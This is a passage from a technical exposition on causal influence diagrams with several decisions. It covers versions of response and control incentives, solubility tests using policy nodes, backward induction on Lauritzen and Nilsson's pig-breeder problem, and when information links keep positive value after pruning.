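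The second implication requires an optimal policy to exist, because otherwise any claim about all optimal policies would be vacuously true. An optimal policy always exists when every variable has finitely many values. With the other rules fixed, the expected utility of a randomised rule is an average over deterministic rules, so some deterministic rule does at least as well. The agent can therefore replace its randomised rules one decision at a time without lowering expected utility, until the whole policy is deterministic. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the best of them is optimal.

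The game with the sure payment s is enough to show that none of the implications can be reversed. The table gives the response incentive on the coin X at D.

| Payment for stopping | A-pre-optimal | A-optimal | E-optimal | E-pre-optimal | Joint value of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.8 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| s = 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| s = 2 | No | No | No | Yes | 0 |

D needs information about the coin only under policies that play rather than stop. At s = 0.8, every optimal policy plays, so the incentive is present under all of them. At s = 1, stopping is as good as playing, so the incentive is present under some optimal policies but not others. At s = 2, no optimal policy plays, so the incentive is present only under suboptimal policies.

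The A-pre-optimal version fails in every row because D' always includes an option that makes the call irrelevant. If the options at D' could only add a separate bonus to the payoff, the best choice at D would depend on the coin whatever was chosen at D', and all four versions would hold.

The same implications hold for graphs. For example, if a graph admits an A-optimal incentive, some model on that graph has one. That model also has an E-optimal incentive, so the graph admits an E-optimal incentive too.

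### The combination lock

In Carey's example of instrumental control, an agent is opening a lock whose code is 9, 9. It makes two decisions, D and D', each a digit from 0 to 9. D sets a dial S, D' sets a dial S', and the utility U is 1 if both dials are correct and 0 otherwise. The relevant paths are D → S → U and D' → S' → U.

If the rule at D is to choose 9, the second decision, D', has an instrumental control incentive on its own dial, S'. The lock opens when D' also chooses 9. Applying the definition means keeping D' at 9 but setting S' to the value it would have had under another choice, such as 4. The lock then stays shut, and the utility falls from 1 to 0.

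If the rule at D is instead to choose 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows. All ten choices at D' are then optimal, and changing S' leaves the utility at 0. The incentive disappears even though the graph and the utility function are the same as before.

Every optimal policy chooses 9 at D, so the incentive is A-optimal, which implies that it is also E-optimal and E-pre-optimal. It is not A-pre-optimal, because that criterion considers all policies, including the one that chooses 8.

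There can be an incentive to control the second dial even if the first digit isn't always correct. Suppose that D chooses 9 with probability p. If D' also chooses 9, the lock opens with probability p, and otherwise it stays shut. D' therefore has an incentive to control its dial whenever p is greater than zero. Choosing the right second digit increases expected utility by p, which is only 0.1 if D picks the first digit uniformly at random.

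### Two decisions that have to agree

The lock problem has only one good policy. Many problems have several, and the following example, derived from the definitions, shows what happens to an incentive in that case. D observes a fair coin X and chooses 0 or 1. D' observes both X and D, and also chooses 0 or 1. The utility is 1 if the two choices agree and 0 if they differ. The coin affects the utility only through the decisions.

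What D needs to know depends on the rule at D'.

| Rule at D' | Best expected utility if D sees X | Best expected utility if D does not see X | Value of X at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the opposite of D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If D' copies the coin X, the only best rule at D is to copy X too, so D has a response incentive on X. If D' always chooses 0, D should also choose 0, and observing X doesn't help. If D' copies D, the decisions agree whatever D does.

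Each of the first three rules is part of an optimal policy, since each allows a utility of 1. The response incentive on X at D is therefore E-optimal but not A-optimal. The joint value of information is 0, because an agent that loses the link from X to D can choose 0 both times instead. An analyst who took the "copy X" policy as given would find that D depends on the coin and that removing the link from X to D would lower expected utility by 0.5. Both findings are correct for that policy, but the agent could avoid the loss by changing its rule at D'.

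Changing the numbers in this model cannot give X a positive joint value. The utility on this graph depends only on the two decisions, so the agent can always choose a pair (d, d') with the highest expected utility without observing anything at either decision. Therefore no model on this graph has an A-optimal response incentive on X at D.

In the coordination game, D also has an instrumental control incentive on D' under some optimal policies but not others. The incentive is present when D' copies D. If D chose 0 but D' took the value it would have had if D had chosen 1, the two would disagree and the utility would fall from 1 to 0. When D' always chooses 0, D cannot affect it, so there is no such incentive.

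van Merwijk and colleagues discuss a close relative of this game, in which the utility is 1 if D' equals the coin. D' observes the coin and also receives a message that depends on D. If D' simply passes on the message, D has to observe the coin and report it, and the observation is worth 0.5. But D can also choose 0 every time while D' copies the coin directly, so the joint value at D is 0. In this case, the zero is a feature of the particular model. They show that different payoffs and probabilities on the same graph can make the coin valuable to D, by giving D' a reason to pass on what it receives. In the coordination game, no choice of payoffs could do the same.

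### Using the single-decision tests to rule incentives out

Carey's second proposition gives a way to rule out all four versions at once:

1. Pick the decision of interest, D, and turn every other decision into a chance node. The links into those decisions become ordinary arrows.
2. Apply the single-decision test for a response, instrumental control or impact incentive to the new graph.
3. If the test rules the incentive out, then D has none of the four versions of it, in any model on the original graph.

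If some model on the original graph had the weakest version of the incentive, the E-pre-optimal one, there would be rules for the other decisions that gave D the incentive. Fixing those rules produces a single-decision model on the new graph. That model would have an incentive that the single-decision test ruled out, which is impossible because the test is sound. The other three versions each imply the weakest, so they are ruled out too.

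Suppose D' in the coordination game no longer observed the coin. The arrows would then be X → D, D → D', D → U and D' → U. With D' as a chance node, every path from X to U starts with X → D and continues along an arrow out of D, so D blocks it. The observation is therefore nonrequisite, and the test rules out a response incentive on X. Since the proposition covers all rules at D', this conclusion holds even if the rule there is suboptimal.

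Restoring the link X → D' opens the path X → D' → U. X then becomes requisite at D, and the graph passes the test. The procedure allows only links into D to be deleted as nonrequisite, because it treats D' as a chance node whose links are fixed.

Carey and colleagues note that the single-decision test can still rule out value of information. An observation that fails the test has no value, whatever fixed rules the other decisions follow. Those rules could be the ones in an optimal policy, so by the earlier inequality the observation's joint value is also zero.

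### What it means to pass

For the weakest version, the E-pre-optimal one, the single-decision tests are complete as well as sound. If the modified graph passes, some single-decision model on it has the incentive. This model assigns a function to every node other than D, including the nodes that used to be decisions. When those nodes are turned back into decisions, the agent can adopt the same functions as its rules. It may have no good reason to do so, but the E-pre-optimal version requires only that it could. Carey makes this argument only for this version.

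The tests are also complete for the E-optimal version, meaning that any graph that passes has some model in which the incentive is present under at least one optimal policy. This follows from the models constructed in the single-decision proofs. In the exclusive-or model, the best rule at D achieves a utility of 1, the highest possible. The models for response, instrumental control and impact incentives can also reach their highest possible utility. If the agent adopts the functions in one of these models as its rules at the other decisions, the whole policy reaches that maximum, so it is optimal for the whole problem.

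The intended policy is optimal because it reaches the highest payoff, but other optimal policies may not have the same incentive. In the coordination game, "copy X" at both decisions reaches the highest payoff, and so does "always choose 0".

The coordination graph is a counterexample to the tests' completeness for both of the stronger versions. It passes the single-decision test for a response incentive on X at D, yet the incentive is not A-optimal in any model on the graph. Since A-pre-optimality implies A-optimality, the incentive is never A-pre-optimal either.

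Van Merwijk and colleagues give an even smaller counterexample, the graph of the coin game in which the agent also chooses the coin Z. When Z is treated as a chance node, the graph passes the test for a response incentive on Z at D. But the agent can decide on the best pair of choices in advance, whatever the payoffs, so observing Z has zero joint value in every model.

The graph admits an E-optimal response incentive on Z, because tossing the coin fairly and calling the result is also an optimal policy, but it does not admit an A-optimal one.

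Completeness for the A-optimal version would require a different kind of proof, using a model in which the agent has no equally good alternative for its other decision rules. For value of information, such proofs exist mainly for soluble diagrams, where the agent can choose the rule for a later decision without knowing the rules for earlier ones.

### Trained agents and agents that are still learning

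Carey suggests using the two optimal versions for a fully trained model, and the two pre-optimal versions if suboptimal policies are also of interest. The choice within each pair depends on whether the aim is to predict an incentive or to rule it out.

If training reliably finds an optimal policy, an A-optimal incentive will be present whichever optimum it finds, but an incentive that is only E-optimal may or may not be. Two agents trained on the coordination game could both score 1, with one responding to the coin and the other ignoring it. If X were a sensitive attribute such as race, a designer would have good reason to prefer the second agent, and could insist on it without losing utility. If the incentive were A-optimal, the designer could remove the response only by accepting a lower score or changing the problem.

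Training may also stop short of an optimum. Lauritzen and Nilsson show that their procedure of updating one rule at a time never lowers expected utility, and that it reaches a local maximum after a finite number of rounds if it always picks a deterministic rule.

In the lock example, suppose the procedure starts with the code 8, 8 and keeps the current digit whenever there is a tie. Changing either digit alone leaves the lock shut, so all digits tie and the procedure stops with a utility of 0. At that point, neither decision has an incentive to control its dial. There is still an A-optimal incentive on the second dial, but it describes agents that have solved the problem, so it does not apply to this agent.

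A random start avoids the trap, and Lauritzen and Nilsson remark that it is typically an advantage. If both digits are uniformly random, the lock opens with probability 0.01. Updating the first digit to its best value, 9, raises the probability to 0.1, and then doing the same for the second digit raises it to 1. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial throughout, but the most that dial can change the probability of opening rises from 0.1 to 1 once the first digit is right. An incentive at one decision can therefore grow because the agent has improved its choice at another.

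For an agent in the middle of learning, the A-pre-optimal version is usually too strict. It requires the incentive to be present under every possible policy at the other decisions, including absurd ones that no learning process would reach. The E-pre-optimal version is too lenient, because it counts the incentive as present even if it arises under only one absurd policy. If the agent's current policy is known, it is more informative to fix that policy at the other decisions, analyse the resulting single-decision model, and repeat the analysis as the policy changes.

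The weakest version is most useful when the single-decision test rules out an incentive at D, because no change in the other decision rules during training can then create one. An analyst can conclude this without knowing how far training has progressed or whether it has found a global maximum.

How much protection this gives depends on the kind of incentive. When there is no directed path from D through X to a utility, the agent cannot affect its utility through X under any policy, good or bad. The absence of a response incentive is a weaker guarantee, because it means only that some best rule at D ignores X. A partly trained agent may not have found a best rule, and even a fully trained one may respond to X when doing so does not lower its expected utility.

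## Solubility: when a later decision can be settled without knowing the rules behind earlier ones

The pig breeder who keeps no records cannot always choose his decision rules one at a time. Lauritzen and Nilsson give his problem the following numbers. A pig has the disease in the first month with probability 0.1. The monthly test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones. An injection costs 100 kroner. In the fourth month a healthy pig sells for 1,000 kroner and an ill one for 300. The probability that a pig is ill next month depends on its health and treatment this month:

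| Health this month | Not injected | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ill | 0.9 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, the best rule in the third month is to inject after a positive test, whatever the breeder did earlier. But the best rule in the second month depends on his rule for the first. If he never injects in the first month, 27% of pigs are ill in the second, and a pig that tests positive has a 75% chance of being ill. He should then inject after a positive test, which gives an expected profit of 727 kroner, compared with 724 if he never injects in the second month. If he injects every pig in the first month, only 14% are ill in the second, and a pig that tests positive has a 57% chance of being ill. He then does slightly better by never injecting in the second month, which gives 655 kroner, compared with 653 if he injects after a positive test.

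The coordination game from the previous section doesn't have this problem. The second decision, D', observes the first, D, and the utility is 1 if they agree. Copying D is optimal at D' whatever rule the agent follows at D.

An influence diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose an optimal rule for each one without knowing the rules for earlier decisions. Solubility depends only on the graph.

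### The test with policy nodes

The test for solubility adds a parent Πᵢ, called a policy node, to every decision Dᵢ. Its value represents the decision rule at Dᵢ, so a path that starts at Πᵢ shows what the choice of that rule could affect or reveal. The policy nodes exist only for the test, and the agent does not observe them.

In the definition that van Merwijk and colleagues use, a graph is soluble if there is an ordering D₁, …, Dₙ of its decisions such that, for every i,

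{Π₁, …, Πᵢ₋₁} ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | Fa(Dᵢ).

The symbol ⊥ means "is d-separated from". U(Dᵢ) is the set of utilities that descend from Dᵢ, and Fa(Dᵢ), the family of Dᵢ, consists of Dᵢ and its observations. The condition requires that, given the agent's observations and the option it is considering, the earlier rules carry no further information about the utilities it can still affect. The earlier rules may still have had a large influence on what the agent observed.

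The condition omits the rules at later decisions because the agent settles those decisions first. The first decision (i = 1) has no earlier rules to check, so every diagram with one decision is soluble.

A decision-maker can observe an earlier choice without knowing the rule behind it. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) describes a card game in which one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees the bet but not the card. What the bet reveals about the card depends on whether the first player bets only on good cards or also bluffs. In the graph, the path Π₁ → D₁ ← card → utility is open because D₁ is a collider that the second player observes.

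### Three small diagrams

The next examples are based on three diagrams in Carey's thesis. In the first, both decisions observe a chance event O, both have arrows to a utility U, and neither observes the other. For the order D₁, D₂, the test requires Π₁ ⊥ U | {D₂, O}. This fails because the path Π₁ → D₁ → U is a chain whose middle node, D₁, is not in {D₂, O}, so the path is open. The order D₂, D₁ fails in the same way because of the path Π₂ → D₂ → U. There are no other orders, so the diagram is insoluble.

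The second diagram adds the information link D₁ → D₂, which gives it perfect recall. The condition for the order D₁, D₂ is now Π₁ ⊥ U | {D₂, O, D₁}. Every path from Π₁ begins with the arrow into D₁. If the path continues forwards out of D₁, it is blocked there because D₁ is known. If it turns back to O, D₁ is a collider and knowing it opens the path, but O is also known and blocks it. The diagram is therefore soluble. The reverse order still fails, because D₁ is made before D₂ and cannot observe it.

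The third diagram is soluble even though the agent forgets. It can be read as a driver's two-day trip. On the first day, the driver sees the weather O₁ and picks a road D₁. The road leads to a town S, and the cost of the day's drive, U₁, depends on the weather and the road. On the second day, the driver sees the town and the new weather O₂, but remembers neither the first day's weather nor the road. The second day's cost, U₂, depends on S, O₂ and the driver's second choice, D₂.

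The second choice affects only U₂, so the condition for the order D₁, D₂ is Π₁ ⊥ U₂ | {D₂, S, O₂}. There are three kinds of path to check:

- Π₁ → D₁ → S → U₂ is blocked at S, which the driver knows.
- Π₁ → D₁ → U₁ reaches a dead end, because a utility has no children and U₁ would be an unknown collider on any path that continued.
- Π₁ → D₁ ← O₁ → U₁ gets past D₁, because S is a known descendant of that collider, but it reaches the same dead end.

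The driver can therefore choose the best road from the present town without knowing how the first road was chosen.

The third path shows how the example could fail. If snow on the first day made the roads worse on the second, there would be an arrow O₁ → U₂, and the path Π₁ → D₁ ← O₁ → U₂ would be open. The town where the driver wakes up would then be evidence about the first day's weather. A driver who takes the valley road only in snow could infer from waking up in the valley that it had snowed, but only by knowing that rule.

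### Perfect recall guarantees solubility

To prove that perfect recall implies solubility, put the decisions in the order in which the agent remembers them, and take any earlier decision Dⱼ and later decision Dᵢ. With perfect recall, the agent knows Dⱼ and everything observed there when it makes decision Dᵢ. The only arrow at Πⱼ leads to Dⱼ, so every path from Πⱼ to a utility must do one of two things next:

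1. It leaves Dⱼ along an outgoing arrow. Then Dⱼ is the middle of a chain and is known, so it blocks the path.
2. It goes back along an arrow from one of Dⱼ's observations, W. Then Dⱼ is a known collider and lets the path through. But W has an arrow pointing out of it along this path, so W is not a collider, and since W is known it blocks the path.

This holds for every earlier decision, so all the earlier policy nodes are d-separated from the utilities that Dᵢ can affect.

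The driver example shows that the converse is false.

Zhang (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Decision Networks*, gave three reasons to allow diagrams without perfect recall. First, in a Markov decision process (a standard model of repeated choice), the current state contains everything relevant about the past, so the best action depends only on that state. Second, several people may share the decisions but be unable to pass on everything they know. Third, when an analyst simplifies a diagram by deleting useless information links, the simplified diagram usually no longer has perfect recall.

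### Working backwards to an optimal policy

In a soluble diagram, the agent can find an optimal policy as follows:

1. Find a decision whose best rule does not depend on the rules at the other decisions.
2. For each combination of observations at that decision, choose the option with the highest expected utility.
3. Fix this rule and treat the decision as a chance node.
4. Repeat with the decisions that remain.

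This is backward induction, the method people use to solve a decision tree from its final branches, applied to a graph.

The breeder's problem becomes soluble if he also learns each month whether the pig was ill the month before, and remembers that month's test result and treatment. Lauritzen and Nilsson introduce this version, which is unrealistic because nobody observes the disease directly. They report that its best policy has an expected profit of 732 kroner, and the calculation below reproduces that figure from their numbers.

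The third month's decision can be settled first, because earlier rules can affect the pig's later health only through its health and treatment in the second month, and the breeder knows both. Without an injection, a pig that is healthy in the third month has an expected price of 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 300 = 860 kroner, and an ill pig has an expected price of 370. An injection raises these to 930 and 650, so it is worth 70 kroner for a healthy pig and 280 for an ill one. If q is the probability of illness after the test, the breeder should inject if 70 + 210q is more than the injection's cost of 100 kroner, or q > 1/7. The breeder should therefore inject a pig that was healthy in the second month only after a positive test, and a pig that was ill that month whatever the test result.

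The breeder now fixes this rule and looks at the second month. If a pig is healthy then and gets no injection, it tests positive in the third month with probability 0.24. After a positive test, the chance of illness is two in three, so the breeder injects and expects 643 kroner after the cost. Otherwise he does not inject and expects 834. The average is 788. With an injection in the second month, the same calculation gives 823 before paying for that injection. For a pig that is ill in the second month, the figures are 578 without an injection and 690 with one, again before paying for it. The breeder works out the first month the same way, using the rules for both later months.

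| Month, in the order settled | Value of injecting a healthy pig | Value of injecting an ill pig | Inject if the chance of illness is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 70 | 280 | 14% |
| Second | 34 | 112 | 85% |
| First | 21 | 78 | Never |

In the second month, the chance of illness exceeds 85% only when a pig that was ill in the first month tests positive again. In the first month an injection is never worth its cost. Together these rules give the expected profit of 732 kroner.

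Once the breeder knows the pig's true health in the previous month, he can ignore that month's test. He then has eight possible combinations of observations in each of the last two months and two possible observations in the first, and he makes a separate choice for each of these 18 cases. An exhaustive search would compare all 2¹⁸, or 262,144, deterministic policies.

### Why the result is a global optimum

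Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the rules that backward induction finds, and let π be any other policy. The rule δₙ is best at Dₙ whatever the earlier rules are, so substituting it into π cannot lower the expected utility. With δₙ in place, δₙ₋₁ is best at Dₙ₋₁ whatever the earlier rules are, so substituting it cannot lower the expected utility either. After n such substitutions, π has become the backward-induction policy and its expected utility has not fallen at any step, so no policy can do better than backward induction.

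The solubility condition guarantees that each δᵢ exists. Given observations o, the expected value of an option d is the expected sum of the utilities in U(Dᵢ) plus the expected sum of the other utilities, which d does not affect. By d-separation, the first sum does not depend on the rules for earlier decisions, so the same option is best under all of them.

When the agent optimises a later decision, its earlier choices need to be random, because some observations may never occur under its current rules. Suppose that in the combination lock with code 9, 9, the agent can see the first digit when it chooses the second, which gives the diagram perfect recall. An agent that starts with the rule "choose 8" at both decisions can get stuck, because that rule is a best reply at the second decision as long as the first digit is never 9. If the first digit is random, the agent will sometimes see a 9,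 so its best reply has to include choosing 9 in that case. It can then return to the first decision and choose 9 there.

Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore start from a policy that chooses uniformly at random at every decision. They prove that, at the decision they settle first, a best reply to this policy is also a best reply to every other policy. Any starting policy that gives each option a positive probability would work. They point out that two earlier results by Zhang, Qi and Poole are inaccurate because they omit this requirement.

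Without solubility, settling one decision at a time can leave the agent at a local optimum, as in the urn game. The hardness result of Mauá and colleagues holds even for graphs that are close to a tree. The expected utility of a given policy is easy to compute on such graphs, so the hard part is choosing rules that depend on one another.

The soluble version of the breeder's problem gives him more information, so its optimum of 732 kroner is an upper bound on what he can earn in the original problem, where he has no records. The policy that Lauritzen and Nilsson found for the original problem earns 727, so they knew from the bound that it was within 5 kroner of the best. With full records of tests and treatments, but no knowledge of the disease, the optimum is 729.

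### Finding the order

Solubility can be checked by testing pairs of decisions instead of trying every ordering. Koller and Milch say that D strategically relies on D' if the best rule at D can depend on the rule at D'. Their graphical test adds a policy node to D' and checks whether, given the family of D, that node has an open path to a utility that D can affect. A diagram with ten decisions needs only 90 of these tests, although it has more than three million possible orderings.

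The results can be drawn as a relevance graph, with an arrow between two decisions wherever one relies on the other. A single-agent diagram is soluble exactly when its relevance graph has no cycles. The agent can then start with any decision that relies on no other, fix its rule, remove it from the relevance graph and continue. (In their 2001 paper, Koller and Milch draw the arrow from D to the decision it relies on, but they reversed this convention in 2003.)

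The order in which decisions can be settled need not be the reverse of their order in time. In one of Koller and Milch's examples, Alice wants an ocean view from a patio she may build, but a tree in Bob's garden blocks it. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob then sees whether the tree looks sick and decides whether to call a tree doctor. Finally, Alice sees whether the doctor came and decides whether to build the patio.

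Bob's decision is second in time but can be settled first, because he doesn't care about the patio and can learn what he needs from the tree's condition, whether or not Alice poisoned it. Alice's patio decision comes next, because she needs Bob's rule to judge the tree's condition from a visit by the doctor. The decision to use poison comes last, since its value depends on both of the others.

With a single agent, there is less freedom in the order in which decisions can be settled, because all the utilities belong to the same agent. Suppose a directed path leads from D to D', and D' affects some utility. Then D can also affect that utility through D'. The agent cannot observe D' or anything downstream of it when choosing D, since that would create a cycle. The path from the policy node of D' through D' to the utility is therefore open, so D relies on D', and D' must be settled first.

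If no directed path connects two decisions, it doesn't matter which is made first. They rely on each other if some utility node descends from both, and otherwise neither does. Suppose an agent sees one fair coin on Monday and another on Tuesday, forgets the first, and each day guesses how many of the two coins show heads. Each correct guess earns a separate payment. If each payment has its own utility node, no utility node descends from both guesses, and the agent can settle the rules for Monday and Tuesday in either order. If an analyst drew the total payment as a single utility node, it would descend from both guesses and the diagram would be insoluble, although the game had not changed. It therefore helps to draw separate payoffs as separate nodes.

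### Pruning can make a diagram soluble

An information link that has no value can still make a graph insoluble. The following small example has three decisions:

- D₁ observes a coin T.
- D₂ observes D₁.
- D₃ observes both D₂ and T.
- The utility U depends only on D₂ and D₃.

D₁ relies on D₂ because D₂ comes later and affects U. D₂ also relies on D₁ because the path Π₁ → D₁ ← T → D₃ → U is open when the agent makes decision D₂. The agent knows D₁, which opens the path at that collider, and it doesn't know T or D₃, so neither blocks the path. Because the two decisions rely on each other, the diagram is insoluble.

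However, once the agent knows D₂ and D₃, the coin T provides no further information about U, so the link T → D₃ is nonrequisite. Deleting it removes the open path, so D₂ no longer relies on D₁. The diagram is then soluble in the order D₁, D₂, D₃. For instance, if the utility is 1 when D₂ and D₃ match, the agent should copy D₂ at D₃, and can then do anything at the first two decisions.

Lauritzen and Nilsson mention a similar case in the breeder's problem. They take the soluble version and move one link, so that the breeder recalls the first month's test in the third month but not in the second. This makes the graph insoluble, but its minimal reduction is soluble. An optimal policy for a minimal reduction is also optimal for the original diagram, so backward induction on the reduction solves the original problem.

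Their algorithm prunes links while searching for an order in which to settle the decisions. It looks for a decision that can be settled without knowing the rules for the others, deletes the nonrequisite links into it, and treats it as a chance node. If no such decision exists, it deletes the nonrequisite links into all the remaining decisions and looks again. If there are none to delete, it stops and reports that the minimal reduction is insoluble. This is the result for the breeder's original problem without records.

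Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that pruning a soluble diagram always leaves it soluble. Adding a link, however, can destroy solubility, as adding T → D₃ would in the pruned example. To test whether an agent would benefit from observing something new, van Merwijk and colleagues add the corresponding link and apply their criterion for value of information. That criterion is complete for chance events only if the enlarged graph is soluble.

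### How the condition developed

Zhang's thesis, and a journal article of the same name with Runping Qi and David Poole, began with the question of when a decision problem can be solved one decision at a time. Zhang calls such problems stepwise-solvable, and proved that stepwise-decomposability is the weakest graphical condition that guarantees stepwise-solvability.

Nilsson and Lauritzen followed in 2000 with a method for removing unneeded information links. In their 2001 paper, they call a decision extremal if its family d-separates the utilities it can affect from the families of all the other decisions. A diagram is soluble in their sense if the agent can repeatedly find an extremal decision, settle it and treat it as a chance node. They observe that every decision that passes Zhang, Qi and Poole's corresponding test is extremal but the converse is false, so a diagram can be soluble without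 being stepwise-decomposable. They do not discuss how this fits with Zhang's theorem.

The 2001 definition is slightly stricter than the one with policy nodes, because it tests the other decisions' observations as well as their rules. In the game with two coins, Tuesday's coin belongs to the family of Tuesday's guess and affects whether Monday's guess is correct, so Monday's guess is not extremal. By the same argument, neither is Tuesday's. Pruning does not help, since each coin is requisite for the guess made on its day. Yet the best rule for each guess does not depend on the rule for the other, and the test with policy nodes correctly classes the diagram as soluble.

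Koller and Milch arrived at the policy-node test while looking for a way to compute Nash equilibria without writing out a whole game tree (journal version: Koller and Milch, 2003). They prove that the test is sound and complete, but a particular model may still be easier to solve than its graph suggests. For example, the breeder's third-month rule is the same whatever he does earlier, although the graph allows it to depend on the earlier rules.

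The relevance graph is useful even when it has cycles, because decisions that rely on one another can be solved together as a group. Koller and Milch test this on a game in which pairs of landowners, facing each other across a new road, take turns choosing what to build. The two owners in a pair choose at the same time, and each pair forms one group. With 34 owners, the game tree would have 3⁶⁸ endpoints, but solving the pairs one after another took about 1 hour and 21 minutes.

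*Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) introduced the name "sufficient recall" for games in which no agent's own decisions form a cycle in the relevance graph. With one agent, this is the same condition as solubility with policy nodes. The paper's example of what can go wrong without sufficient recall is a film star who chooses between two restaurants on two nights a week apart. On the first night, the star wants to avoid a robot fan who is trying to guess the star's choice. The star also gains from choosing the same restaurant both times, but will not remember the first choice.

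If the star chooses at random each night, the choices match only half the time. But on both nights the star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot does not. If the star went to the sponsor's restaurant both times, the choices would always match and the robot would still have to guess. The star would gain nothing by using this information on only one night. A procedure that starts with no information links and restores only those that help at a single decision would therefore restore neither link. Milch and Koller prove that this cannot happen with sufficient recall. In that case, if no agent would gain by using the missing information at any one decision, no agent would gain by using it at several.

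## Value of information in soluble diagrams

If a diagram is soluble, its graph alone determines which chance events could be worth observing. The test is to prune the graph to its minimal reduction and see which information links are left. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the theorem behind this test:

*Suppose a soluble graph contains an information link X → D, where X is a chance node. Some model on the graph gives X positive value of information at D if and only if the minimal reduction still contains X → D.*

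Value here means joint value, so the agent may change all its decision rules when it loses the link.

Van Merwijk and colleagues credit Nilsson and Lauritzen with the soundness half of the theorem, that a pruned link never has value. Van Merwijk and colleagues are the first to prove the completeness half, that every surviving link from a chance node is valuable in at least one model, for diagrams with several decisions.

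### Why pruning takes more than one round

In the coordination game, D' observes both the coin X and the decision D. The link X → D is requisite only because D' might respond to the coin, so the link becomes nonrequisite once pruning deletes X → D'. An analyst who tested every link once, on the original graph, would keep X → D, although the coin has no joint value at D in any model.

Lauritzen and Nilsson prove that a nonrequisite link stays nonrequisite when other nonrequisite links are deleted, so the order of deletion does not affect the final graph. A requisite link can become nonrequisite after a deletion, as X → D did, so in general the analyst has to keep testing until a full round finds nothing to delete.

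For diagrams that are soluble in Lauritzen and Nilsson's slightly stricter sense, one pass is enough if the analyst visits the decisions in the order that backward induction solves them. The links kept at each decision then stay requisite regardless of which links are deleted at decisions visited later. In the coordination game, this pass visits D' first and deletes X → D', then visits D and deletes X → D.

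Nilsson and Lauritzen work through a diagram with four decisions in which no-forgetting adds links from every earlier decision to every later one. The backward pass deletes the links from the first and third decisions to the fourth, and then the link from the first to the third. In the pruned diagram, the largest group of variables their algorithm has to handle together has four members, compared with six for an older method that uses the unpruned diagram.

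### Pruned links have no value

The criterion is sound because deleting a nonrequisite link leaves the best attainable utility unchanged. Suppose W → D is nonrequisite, and take any optimal policy. If the rules at the other decisions are held fixed, the single-decision argument applies, so D has a best rule that ignores W. Switching to this rule does not lower the expected utility, and the agent could follow the new policy without the link.

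It doesn't immediately follow that a pruned link has zero value. The value of X compares the original graph with a graph that lacks only X → D, and the pruning may have had to delete other links before it could delete that one. To close this gap, fix the probabilities and payoffs. Let G be the original graph, G⁻ the graph without X → D, and G* the minimal reduction. Each graph in this list has at least as many information links as the next, and extra observations cannot hurt an optimal agent. Therefore

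V*(G) ≥ V*(G⁻) ≥ V*(G*).

Every deletion preserved the best attainable utility, so V*(G*) = V*(G). V*(G*), V*(G⁻) and V*(G) are therefore all equal, and the value of X, which is V*(G) − V*(G⁻), is zero.

This argument does not assume that the diagram is soluble. Van Merwijk and colleagues support soundness with a theorem from Nilsson and Lauritzen's 2000 paper that covers only soluble diagrams, but Lauritzen and Nilsson's 2001 proof applies to any limited-memory diagram. Mauá and colleagues likewise prune diagrams without checking that they are soluble. The proof also works when the observation W is an earlier decision. So if an analyst can prune a link, it has no value, whatever kind of observation it carries and whether or not the diagram is soluble.

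Lauritzen and Nilsson's result also covers local maxima, so a policy that is a local maximum in the pruned diagram is still one in the original. An agent stuck at such a policy could not do better by changing its policy at a single decision to use the deleted links.

### Surviving links whose paths avoid other decisions

Completeness requires that, for every link X → D that survives pruning, there is a model in which observing X is valuable. Such a link was also requisite in the original graph, since a nonrequisite link never becomes requisite during pruning. The original graph therefore contains the control path and info path that the single-decision construction needs. For each collider on the info path, it also contains an observation path from the collider to D that ends in an information link.

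In the easy case, none of these paths passes through another decision. We can then give every other decision a single option, which leaves a problem with one decision. The exclusive-or construction applies to it unchanged.

In the pig breeder's problem without records, for example, the info path runs from the first month's test back to the pig's health in that month, then forward through its health in the second, third and fourth months to the sale price. The control path runs from the first treatment to health in the second month and then through the same nodes. Neither path goes through a later treatment. Suppose health in the first month is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the test reports it exactly. Suppose also that health in the second month is 1 if the treatment matches health in the first month and 0 otherwise, and that the later health nodes and the sale price copy that value.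 The first test is then worth 0.5. Similar models make the second and third tests valuable.

The breeder's diagram is insoluble, but the easy case doesn't require solubility. An observation whose paths avoid the other decisions can have value in any diagram.

With Lauritzen and Nilsson's actual numbers, the tests are worth little. Under the best policy, the breeder never injects in the first month, so the first test is worth nothing. The second test is worth about 3 kroner, because without it he would never inject in the second month. Without the third test, he would inject every pig in the third month and none earlier, which earns 721 kroner instead of 727, so that test is worth about 6 kroner.

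### A later decision that can compensate

The construction can fail if a path passes through a later decision. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a soluble graph that has two decisions, D and D'. With the nodes renamed to match the earlier examples, it has these arrows:

- A fair coin X has arrows to D, to D' and to the utility U.
- D has an arrow to a message M, which D' observes.
- A hidden variable B has arrows to U and to a hint H, which D' also observes.
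- The message M has an arrow to the hint H.
- D' has an arrow to U.

The graph is soluble because D' observes both X and M, and any path from the policy node of D goes either forward through M or back through X. All the information links are requisite, so the graph is its own minimal reduction. The theorem therefore implies that some model makes X valuable at D.

The single-decision construction does not produce such a model. The obvious info path is X → U, and every control path goes through D', for example D → M → D' → U. These paths give the message game described earlier, in which D' can ignore the message and copy the coin directly, so observing X at D has no value. The model must therefore make copying M worthwhile.

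### Paying the later decision to repeat the message

The repair uses a second info path, M → H ← B → U, which makes the message valuable at D'.

1. B consists of two independent fair bits, which we call bit 0 and bit 1.
2. D is 0 or 1, and M copies D.
3. H reveals the bit of B that the message picks out. If M = 1, for example, H equals bit 1.
4. D' names one of the two bits and states its value.
5. U is the sum of two payments. The first is 1 if the position that D' names equals the coin X. The second is 1 if the value that D' states for that bit is correct.

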